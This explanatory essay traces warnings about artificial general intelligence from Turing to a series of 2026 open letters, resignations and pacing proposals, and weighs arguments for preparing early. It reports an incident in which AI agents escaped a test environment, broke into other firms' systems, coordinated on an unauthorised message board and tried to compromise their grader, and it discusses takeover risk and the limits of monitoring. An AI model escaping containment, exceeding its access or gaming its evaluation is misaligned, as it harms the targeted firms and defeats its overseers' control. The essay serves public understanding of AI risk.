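# Warnings to prepare for artificial general intelligence, and how industry, the media and the public receive them

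## AGI and the history of warnings about it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a broad range of intellectual tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess or translates menus. Scientists began warning in the 1950s, well before the term was in common use, that such machines might be built and that people might fail to control them. These warnings include a claim that AGI may arrive, and most also include a demand that somebody act before it does. The claim has changed little in seventy-five years, but the people making it and their demands have changed a good deal. Since 2023, many of the most prominent warnings have come from inside the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few others).

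### Why people disagree on whether AGI is here

Most news reports define AGI by ability. In a typical example, ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) defines it as AI that equals or beats people at a wide range of intellectual tasks, though it adds that the term is loose. OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines AGI by the work it can do, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

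Two people can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is AGI. For example, a model might prove new theorems, write good software and pass the bar exam, but go off course halfway through a two-week project and need a person to correct it. Someone who defines AGI by ability could fairly call this model AGI, since it matches people on a great many intellectual tasks, but it would not meet the charter's definition because no employer could leave it to do most jobs unsupervised.

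This is roughly the situation in 2026. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of the evidence, as finding that current systems solve advanced problems in mathematics and science but still make basic errors in multi-step projects. Both definitions also leave open whether the human standard is the average adult, a competent professional or the best specialist alive, and these differ greatly.

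Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defines it more strictly as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way", as quoted by Outlook India. Here too, people disagree about whether existing systems qualify. Elon Musk wrote on 22 November 2026 that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", as Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns* (2026) reports. Outlook India, however, calls superintelligence hypothetical and notes that there is no generally agreed technical threshold for it.

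Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round. It comes in degrees. AI systems already write code and run experiments for their developers, but according to Outlook India, no AI has yet developed its own successor without people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen". Both statements can be true if Amodei counts the partial stage, in which people still direct the work.

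An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. An estimate of the chance that AI "kills all humans" should therefore be lower than an estimate of existential risk, because it leaves out futures in which people survive but no longer decide anything important.

### From Turing to the letters

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who developed much of the theory of computing, argued in a 1951 lecture that once machines could think, they would soon surpass human abilities. He said that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, but he didn't say when or suggest what to do about it.

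Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave a more specific warning in a 1960 article in *Science*. He feared a machine that pursues the objective people gave it, faster than they can step in, when that objective turns out not to be the one they wanted. So he asked that people be quite sure of the purpose before they start the machine. Researchers now call this the alignment problem, meaning the problem of getting an AI system to do what its developers intend. ABC News summarises Wiener as warning that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives, which is a bit different from his point.

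I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, set out the argument behind recursive self-improvement in 1965. If a machine surpassed every human at every intellectual activity, it would also be better at designing machines. It could then design a better machine than people can, that machine could do the same, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the first such machine in the twentieth century, which did not happen. Good both feared the machine and wanted it built, a position that is now about sixty years old. He opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building the machine early, and added the condition that it be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

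Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, turned these scattered remarks into a book-length argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that an agent with almost any final goal has reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both help it achieve the goal. He concluded that people need a way to control a superintelligence before they build one, as they may not get a second try, and he called for research to find it.

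An open letter published on 12 January 2015 also called for research. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks to humanity, had circulated it at a conference in Puerto Rico. Over 150 people signed at first, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, Musk, the founders of DeepMind and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. They called AI's potential benefits huge and thought that ending disease and poverty was "not unfathomable". They asked for research on how to reap these benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls", but did not ask any company to slow down. The letter gave the technical aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An attached twelve-page document divided the research into four areas: verification (whether a system meets its specification), validity (whether the specification was right), security, and control (whether people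 can still repair a system that they got wrong). Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, wanted wording that could be signed both by people who feared extinction and by people who found such fears overblown.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The signatories warned of AI-generated propaganda, the automation of jobs, human obsolescence and a society-wide loss of control. They wanted independent audits before training runs, public money for safety research, and a shift towards making systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent". More than 30,000 people signed, including Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive. No general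 pause followed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned of extinction from AI for two decades, thought six months was far too short and called for an indefinite halt.

Geoffrey Hinton announced on 1 May 2023 that he had left Google, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had done much of the research on neural networks that current AI is built on. He told *The New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were thirty to fifty years away or more, but no longer thought so. He was the first founder of the dominant method in AI to leave a leading company and warn about where that method was heading.

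The one-sentence Statement on AI Risk followed four weeks later. It states that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. TIME reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Amodei had signed it, as had Hinton. None of the three executives had signed the pause letter. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, a comparison of these texts, plausibly explains the difference by noting that the pause letter contained a restriction, while the statement stressed extinction and proposed none. If so, the executives were willing to acknowledge a grave danger as long as the text did not commit them to any particular action.

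In June 2024, current and former staff of frontier AI developers published an open letter, "A Right to Warn", complaining that they could not speak freely about risk. According to AI for Less Suffering, they asked their companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, set up an anonymous channel for reporting concerns, tolerate open criticism, and not retaliate against those who go public after other routes fail.

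The demands became stronger in the autumn of 2025, mostly among people outside the companies. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues the claim in its title. They want an international halt. In September more than 200 public figures asked governments at the United Nations to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. In October the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely.

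### The sequence of 2026

Amodei published an essay of nearly 20,000 words on the dangers of powerful AI at the start of the year. The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026) quotes his view that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023.

There was an actual accident in the summer. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its own agents (AI systems that carry out long computer tasks by themselves) had broken out of a sealed test environment and onto the internet, where they got into the systems of at least two other firms, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

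A week later, on 28 July, employees of the frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, reprinted it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Nobody can say how much this would speed up progress, they argue, but capabilities might outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and society may then need time. However, each company and country faces strong pressure not to slow down alone, and the means for slowing down together do not exist yet. The signatories therefore ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing, which means limiting the speed of frontier development without necessarily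 stopping it.

The signatories asked for the means to slow AI down but left open whether anyone should use them. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as being for slowing AI down "if it ever becomes necessary", but Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* describes the letter as a call to regulate the industry and slow it down. Mowshowitz thinks the letter's restraint made the list of names possible. Soares, quoted in Mowshowitz's post, thinks the letter plays down the danger. He cites the phrase about addressing "emerging risks", which readers can take to mean models that break out of test environments, while signatories can take it to mean human extinction.

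The number of signatures grew after launch. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved on launch day, has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 (nearly a quarter) are anonymous. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 a day later, and Scripps News reported nearly 1,400 by September. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduces, divided each company's signatures by its LinkedIn headcount and got 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. LinkedIn headcounts are rough, and people have many reasons not to sign a public letter. Still, the letter is poor evidence of what the typical employee thinks and much better evidence of what company leaders think: Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer Mark Chen and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

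Jacob Coxon went further on 8 September, when he announced his resignation in a thread on X. Coxon, a 27-year-old Cambridge-trained mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge body of data. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes the thread at length. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that his colleagues "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was not a marketing stunt and that executives sounded calmer in the press than in private. He said many people at OpenAI carried on because they had not taken in the stakes, while people at Anthropic had, but thought that nobody else would act responsibly and that they had to get there first.

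IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he told CNN there is "no risk of extinction" right now, because current models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree. But he told *The Wall Street Journal* that in the more aggressive scenarios things could be out of control by the end of 2027. He wanted pacing agreements between American labs, and thought heading off a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

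Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied the same day. According to his LinkedIn profile, he leads its alignment stress-testing team, which looks for holes in the company's own safety work. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". (Scripps News misreported the figure as under 10%.) He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. In a follow-up, he called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about a superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. According to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, added that more senior employees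 tend to be more worried.

Coxon's testimony about what people in the labs believe has decent support, because two senior colleagues with jobs to lose confirmed it under their own names within days. Both work at Anthropic, so their confirmation is much weaker evidence about OpenAI. Whether AI really might kill everyone within ten years is a separate question. Hubinger's figure is a sincere personal judgement, but he published no calculation to show that it is accurate.

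On 12 September, four days after the resignation, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He thinks the 2023 pause proposal made little sense at the time because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from such weak models.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published "Superintelligence is Arriving" on 22 November. TheWrap quotes his plea against a "handover" of society to AI and his view that the next year will strongly affect what follows. Wang was responding to an announcement two days earlier by the mathematician Levent Alpoge, who said he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859, with Anthropic's model Claude. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* reports that the work had passed several important computer checks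 and that independent mathematicians considered it almost certainly valid. Outlook India's article on the same post still lists the hypothesis as unsolved and credits Claude only with improving a related bound. Wang treated the proof as settled and based much of his case for urgency on it.

Within days, insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic called unreleased models too risky to release, according to an Axios report of 24 November relayed in OhmyNews' Korean column *인류 지능 넘어선 AI, 우리는 '사육장의 소' 신세 될까*. The researcher the column quotes is anonymous, so this carries less weight than Hubinger's signed post. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, and he asked for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles, including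 a waiting period of some 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve the next one. A few hours after Amodei's post, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

### What changed, and how people respond

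Turing, Wiener and Good knew computing well, but none of them ran a company building the machine he described. Neither did most of the prominent people who gave warnings in 2014 and 2015, though DeepMind's founders were an early exception. That changed in May 2023, when the heads of three leading labs signed a one-sentence statement about extinction. By 2026, a chief executive, his employees and a rival's chief AI officer were all issuing warnings within a few months of one another.

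The predicted dates have also moved closer, but they refer to different events, so they do not form a countdown. Good's date was for a machine that surpasses everyone at everything. Hubinger's decade is for extinction. The six to twelve months in Amodei's September essay are for a swarm of AI agents that could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would be terrible but would not cause extinction. Good's failed forecast is also an example of an eminent person being wrong about this before.

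The demands began in 2015 with a call for research. Campaigners outside the companies asked for a six-month pause in 2023 and a prohibition, the harshest demand of all, in 2025. Demands in 2026 were first for the tools to pace development and then for pacing itself. Executives were slower than campaigners to support restrictions. They acknowledged the danger in 2023 without calling for any restriction, and only in 2026 did they support a milder one that lets development continue.

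People respond to these warnings in roughly four ways. Some accept them and want to prepare now, while there is time to build safeguards and institutions. Others regard them as a sales pitch, because a company that warns its product is dangerously powerful is also advertising its power. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, suspected some "PR and marketing" in the September messages, and UA.News points out that Amodei's second essay appeared eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading.

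A third group holds that AGI is the wrong thing to prepare for, either because the harms that matter are already here or because AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, with no decisive moment. Others say that developers should not slow down whatever the danger, since a rival company or China would take the lead. A person can hold several of these views at once. Coxon describes colleagues at Anthropic who accept the warning in full and still race to build AGI.

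## The case for preparing before AGI arrives

The argument for preparing early is that preparation takes time. If preparations take ten years and AGI arrives in eight, people who wait for proof that it is coming will start too late. The argument therefore holds even if AGI is not close, as long as there is a real chance that it will arrive before people could finish getting ready.

People who argue for preparing early draw on five claims: very capable systems may come soon, the stakes are very large, institutions need years to adapt, nobody has shown that the methods for controlling such systems will work, and competition stops any one company from waiting. Hardly anyone gives all five equal weight. A reader who accepts only the claims about timing, stakes and slow institutions has a reason to support retraining workers and reforming government agencies. The claims about control and competition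 matter most to people who want developers to slow down or stop.

### Who relies on which premise

Ezra Klein, a columnist at *The New York Times*, based his case for preparing mainly on insiders' claims that AGI is near. In *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* (March 2025), he reported that people from AI labs and from government kept telling him it would arrive within two or three years. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the same paper, wrote later that month in *Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready.* that some company would probably claim in 2026 or 2027 to have built AGI. Such a claim is easier to predict than what AI systems will be able to do.

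Amodei and Wang base their arguments on what the models do. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI now helps build its successors. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, found some independent support for this when it reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. As WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of this to help from AI. But a lot of research consists of working out what to do, which somebody has already done in a well specified task.

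Wang goes further, according to The Free Press Journal. He thinks the scientific problems of making AI more capable are probably solved, and he dates the change to December 2024, when models began acing the AIME, an American maths contest for high-school students. He sees the remaining work as know-how in particular fields, "plumbing" and experimentation. He also expects models to automate AI research, because he considers it far less demanding than the Riemann Hypothesis. This inference is shaky because a computer can check a proof line by line, whereas an AI researcher often has to run an expensive experiment to find out whether an idea works. Wang himself lists experimentation among the remaining gaps.

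In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue for preparing early because the stakes are high and institutions are slow. They say AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while people would need as long as ever to deliberate, hold elections and negotiate treaties. At ten times the speed, the thirteen-day Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day.

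Amodei makes the same point with Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, he notes that within four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Lawmaking is slow by comparison. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT came out between those dates. Amodei also doubts that speed is the only problem. In his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls it "deeply unclear" whether social and political systems are mature enough for the power that AI will bring.

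The best-known evidence that developers cannot yet control their systems is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped, hundreds of them joined the attack, and the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. They also tried to compromise the system that was grading them. The incident shows that current control methods sometimes fail on systems that are still too weak to do great damage, but it provides little evidence about whether better methods would work on much stronger ones.

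Yudkowsky and Soares rest almost their whole case on this premise and decline to say when superintelligence will arrive. They argue that developers grow a model through training rather than design it part by part, so developers cannot choose what it ends up wanting. They also argue that a serious mistake with a superintelligence would leave nobody to correct it. Amodei believes that careful developers can make the risks very small, but the passage where he says so gives no argument for it, as Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

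According to WPXI, Amodei thinks that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A company that stopped for half a year could therefore fall behind its rivals while the field moved on much as before. Still, Anthropic unilaterally delayed a training run by at least six weeks, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that a company can wait a little without investors turning against it.

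### Getting institutions and workers ready

Miles Brundage was OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness until he resigned in October 2024. By readiness he meant being able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially. In his farewell post he wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other frontier lab, nor the world was ready. He left open the separate question of whether they were on track to be ready in time. OpenAI disbanded his team and moved its work elsewhere in the company.

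Brundage made modest requests, mostly to Congress. He wanted it to fund the US AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing AI models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, so that the government would know where advanced chips go after export. He gave no deadline but expected AI to transform work within years rather than decades. According to Lawfare's *Miles Brundage*, he founded and now directs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute.

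Klein thought AGI was two or three years away, yet he asked for surprisingly little. In an interview, he pressed Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former adviser on AI, on what the government planned to do about jobs, but Buchanan had no detailed plan. Klein concluded that people are unprepared partly because nobody is sure what preparing would mean. This is an honest answer, but it doesn't tell readers what to do.

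Roose made the most practical proposals. He wanted governments to modernise the energy grid, strengthen cybersecurity, speed up approval of AI-designed drugs and write rules against the most serious harms. He wanted schools to teach AI literacy and to put social and emotional development ahead of technical skills that may soon be obsolete. He wrote that all of this should start now and was sensible with or without AGI.

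MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to prepare for a much longer list of problems, which they call grand challenges. Besides AI takeover, these include new weapons of mass destruction, small groups using AI to seize power, the treatment of digital minds (AI systems that might have experiences of their own) and the ownership of resources in space. They argue that society shouldn't concentrate on building one well-behaved superintelligence and leave the other problems to it, because some will arrive before it does and some chances to act will be gone by then. For example, rivals can more easily agree to share power while none of them knows who will come out ahead. Early decisions also set precedents, and some measures take years to have any effect, even with a superintelligence's advice. So they want governments and developers to guard against concentrations of power, draft rules for digital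 minds and space, and build AI tools that help officials make decisions, before AI does most research. Their best argument is that some chances to act will disappear, because it holds even for someone who is optimistic about controlling AI.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, spoke in 2026 of a "precious window" for preparing. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that he also endorsed, within 48 hours, Amodei's September proposal on pacing AI development.

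### Slowing the developers down

Amodei wants to slow progress so that safety research has time to catch up. He thinks the extra time is useful now because current models can deceive, cheat and hack, and researchers can study how they come to do so. He believes "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if it is well spent. In his September essay, he proposes three steps but does not insist on their order.

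Companies would begin by letting in embedded evaluators, outside experts from organisations such as METR who would work inside the company much as bank supervisors work inside large banks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes giving them desks, access badges, company laptops and roughly the same permissions as the company's own risk assessors. They would examine the training process as well as the finished model. This step comes first because a company's promise to go slowly gives little assurance if nobody outside can check it. Anthropic immediately committed to embedding evaluators and asked governments to require other companies to do the same. Mowshowitz reports that the labs have since given evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

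The next step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. In Holland & Knight's example of such a limit, a developer whose model can exploit software vulnerabilities by itself at a certain success rate must obtain specified safety certifications before continuing. Companies could also cap the computing power for a training run or restrict the use of AI to improve AI.

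American competition law makes it risky for AI companies to agree to slow down. Under the Sherman Act, courts treat an agreement between competitors as automatically illegal if its only purpose is to restrict output, and they will not weigh the safety benefits against the harm. They do weigh benefits when the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project. The companies would therefore face much less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own timetable, but that would not be an agreement to slow down. For this reason, Amodei wants the government to mediate or to waive the antitrust rules. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes him as calling regulation of all American frontier companies "the most effective method of pacing", since it also covers companies that refuse to cooperate.

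Finally, the United States and its allies would try to reach agreements with China. Amodei would start with a narrow agreement, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and then move on to mandatory testing before release. A mutual "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement could follow. He considers a full global pause unlikely because compliance would be so hard to verify. Meanwhile, he wants the United States to widen its lead over the next three to five years by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. He argues that a larger lead would give both sides more room to negotiate later.

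In his November sequel, Amodei turned part of this into five principles for legislation. According to Mynavi News, developers would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally and before they release it, and they would have to disclose serious incidents. Government bodies or licensed third parties would test and audit models, and the authorities could block any that pose an unacceptable risk. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Authorities could also stop the training or deployment of any model that reaches a given level of capability without matching safeguards. Amodei wants this federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed, and he wants companies that comply with it to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

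The remaining principle is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days between generations. Building a new generation now takes many months, so adding two or three more would slow development only moderately. But if AI could one day design its successor in a week, the wait would limit a company to at most four to six generations a year, however fast its systems worked. Anthropic's own trial version of the wait lasts 14 days, which would allow up to 26 generations a year, so for now it mainly gives researchers time to examine a new model. The principle applies only to large jumps in capability, so a developer could try to avoid the wait by dividing one large jump into several small ones.

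Wang belongs loosely to the pacing camp. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him attacking the industry's "lazy" assumption that superintelligence is inevitable and developers need only make it safe. He finds it hard to imagine people keeping control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or over an AI a thousand times more capable than they are, so he says the whole industry must depart from its "default path". But he does not say what companies should do differently, or whether Meta is on that path too. He comes closest to proposing a measure in a separate post, where he cites Zuckerberg's call for all labs to devote the vast majority of their computing power to serving customers rather than to recursive self-improvement. Auditors could check compliance with such a rule if it specified a percentage.

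### Forbidding superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of more advanced AI soon, because they think nobody can know how much time is left. They propose an international treaty to monitor every large collection of AI chips. In their book they suggest a very low threshold of about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. They would also ban publishing research that makes AI training more efficient, since better methods would let people do dangerous work with fewer chips. As a last resort, they would have the other powers destroy a data centre that a country insisted on building outside the treaty.

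Supporters of this kind of agreement concede that a leading country would give up its technological lead, inspections could expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. They accept these drawbacks because they consider a race to superintelligence worse.

The prohibition in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement is conditional, so it could end. In August, the institute's head, Anthony Aguirre, made the more immediate demand that governments "facilitate a pause on advanced AI development" (Fortune, 2026). He prefers "controllable AI tools" to systems that replace people. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill in Congress that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

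A ban on superintelligence has to specify what is illegal, which is hard without an agreed threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore count chips, even though chips also have many harmless uses, because inspectors can find chips but cannot tell how intelligent a half-trained model will become.

Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first reason would disappear if China joined a pause, though China gets most of the attention in this dispute. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Someone who shares Amodei's confidence in careful engineering would probably still say no. Someone who shares Soares' view of the engineering would say yes, and would find 60 to 90 days between generations absurdly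 short.

### When an early start pays

An invented example shows how the premises fit together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AGI will arrive before preparations that start late can be finished. Preparing in time would prevent a loss of 100 units of value, and starting early uses up 4 units. The expected gain from starting early is 10% of 100, or 10 units, which is well above the 4 used. If the preparations work only 30% of the time, the expected gain falls to 3 units, and starting early is no longer worthwhile.

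Starting early is worthwhile when *p* × *e* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that AGI arrives within the preparation time, *e* is the chance that preparation works, *L* is the loss it would prevent, and *C* is the cost of preparing. The break-even value of *p* is therefore *C* / (*e* × *L*).

| Chance that preparation works | Expected gain if AGI has a 10% chance | Break-even chance of AGI |
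|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 4% |
| 30% | 3 | about 13% |
| 10% | 1 | 40% |

Two people can agree that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in time to matter, and on how bad it would be, but still disagree about whether to act because they differ over whether the proposed measures would work. People who argue publicly about when AGI will arrive often overlook this.

A shorter timeline also raises the chance of AGI but lowers the chance that preparation will succeed. If AGI arrives next year, *p* is close to 100%, but a five-year reform of the school system will achieve almost nothing by then. Very short timelines therefore strengthen the case for quick measures, such as letting evaluators into a company, but do little to support most of Roose's list.

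Some measures could also backfire. Suppose that slowing down averts the loss 30% of the time, but 10% of the time it lets a less careful rival take the lead and causes an equally large loss. The net chance of averting the loss is then 20%, and the break-even chance of AGI rises to 20%. If the measure is at least as likely to cause the loss as to avert it, no chance of AGI is high enough to justify it, so a person can oppose slowing down because they take AGI seriously.

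Those who fear extinction would object that a loss of 100 units is far too small. With a loss of 10,000, the break-even chance at 30% effectiveness drops to about 0.13%, and the date of AGI hardly matters. But if a measure does more harm than good, a larger loss makes it worse.

One difficulty with pacing is measurement. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, argues that nobody can measure the frontier that companies are supposed to pace, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. The New Indian Express adds that an outsider cannot observe a rate of self-improvement. Cold War treaties limited missiles, which satellites could count, and the 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks like one where it is answering users' questions.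 Embedded evaluators would help in countries that admit them.

Mowshowitz worries that even with audits, companies could write risk reports that satisfy the rules but reveal little. He cites Anthropic as evidence, which he says wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law but treats another as the real one.

China may not agree to pause, either. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains, how much harm a loss of control would do and how sure the players are that the prize exists. In some cases both players pause or both race. In others both would like to pause but each fears that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. Amodei fears this last case and wants to prevent it by limiting China's chips.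 In the model, limiting chips does not stop the laggard from sprinting, but it stops if it comes to see a catastrophe as worse. If the model is roughly right, Amodei should put more effort into sharing evidence of accidents with Beijing. The newspaper counts one sentence about this in his essay and three paragraphs about chips. But a model with two players and four parameters leaves out a lot, including the chance that a country with too few chips cannot sprint at all.

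### If AGI is decades away

If the insiders are wrong and AGI is thirty years away, the stakes are just as large. Developers will still feel pressure to rush, but a year of preparation lost to rushing matters less when many years remain to repair the damage. Slow institutions also seem less worrying, since the EU, for example, can pass several laws in thirty years.

This relief depends on how long preparation takes. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, warns that research on AI's risks could easily take decades to mature. If so, preparations might still be incomplete even if AGI is thirty years away, and the argument from lead time would still hold, though it would support patient research and hardly an emergency response.

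The case for pacing AI development mostly fails if today's models are too unlike the eventual AGI to teach researchers much about it. Amodei objected to the pause proposed in 2023 on the grounds that the models were too weak to learn from. Alignment research before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 supports him to some extent, since researchers had nothing like a general system to study and worked mainly on theory and toy experiments. Slowing down under similar conditions now would also postpone the benefits of AI, which Amodei thinks could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

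How much harm a prohibition does depends on what the law forbids. A ban on superintelligence itself does almost no harm while nobody can build it, but a limit on chips would do harm from the first day, because hospitals, banks and universities use the same chips for ordinary work.

Rules that take effect only when a certain capability appears are better suited to uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. Karnofsky calls them if-then commitments. A developer might promise, for example, that if a model can help an amateur build a biological weapon, it will not release the model without specified safeguards. Alaga and Schuett proposed a similar scheme for a whole industry in *Coordinated pausing*. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work, and other developers hear of the failure and pause related work. They resume once they have adequate precautions.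 If the capability never appears, nobody has to pause. The scheme depends on reliable tests, however, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to corrupt their tests.

Karnofsky admits that early rules may be poor and may obstruct progress. He therefore wants companies to publish rough commitments, then test and revise them, as they do with their products. He would judge a company less by the rigour of its first version than by how often it revises the commitments for the better and whether it settles the questions it left open. This is a sensible way to learn if AGI is thirty years away, but it is riskier if AGI is two years away, because a company might get through only a few revisions before the commitments have to work.

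Some measures are worth taking no matter when AGI arrives. AI agents have already broken into companies, so better cybersecurity and compulsory incident reports would be useful even if models never improved again. So would keeping developers liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Retraining is harder to justify because nobody knows which jobs AI will take over, and training people for the wrong jobs wastes their time and public money. Unemployment insurance avoids this problem because it pays out whether a worker lost the job to AI or to a recession.

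## The charge that warnings are a sales pitch

Klein and Roose told their readers to prepare for AGI partly because people inside the AI companies had told them it was close. Such testimony is much weaker evidence if the insiders profit from giving it. Critics often say they do, and call the warnings "hype". The word covers at least four accusations, each with a different account of how a company gains, and a fact that refutes one may not refute the others.

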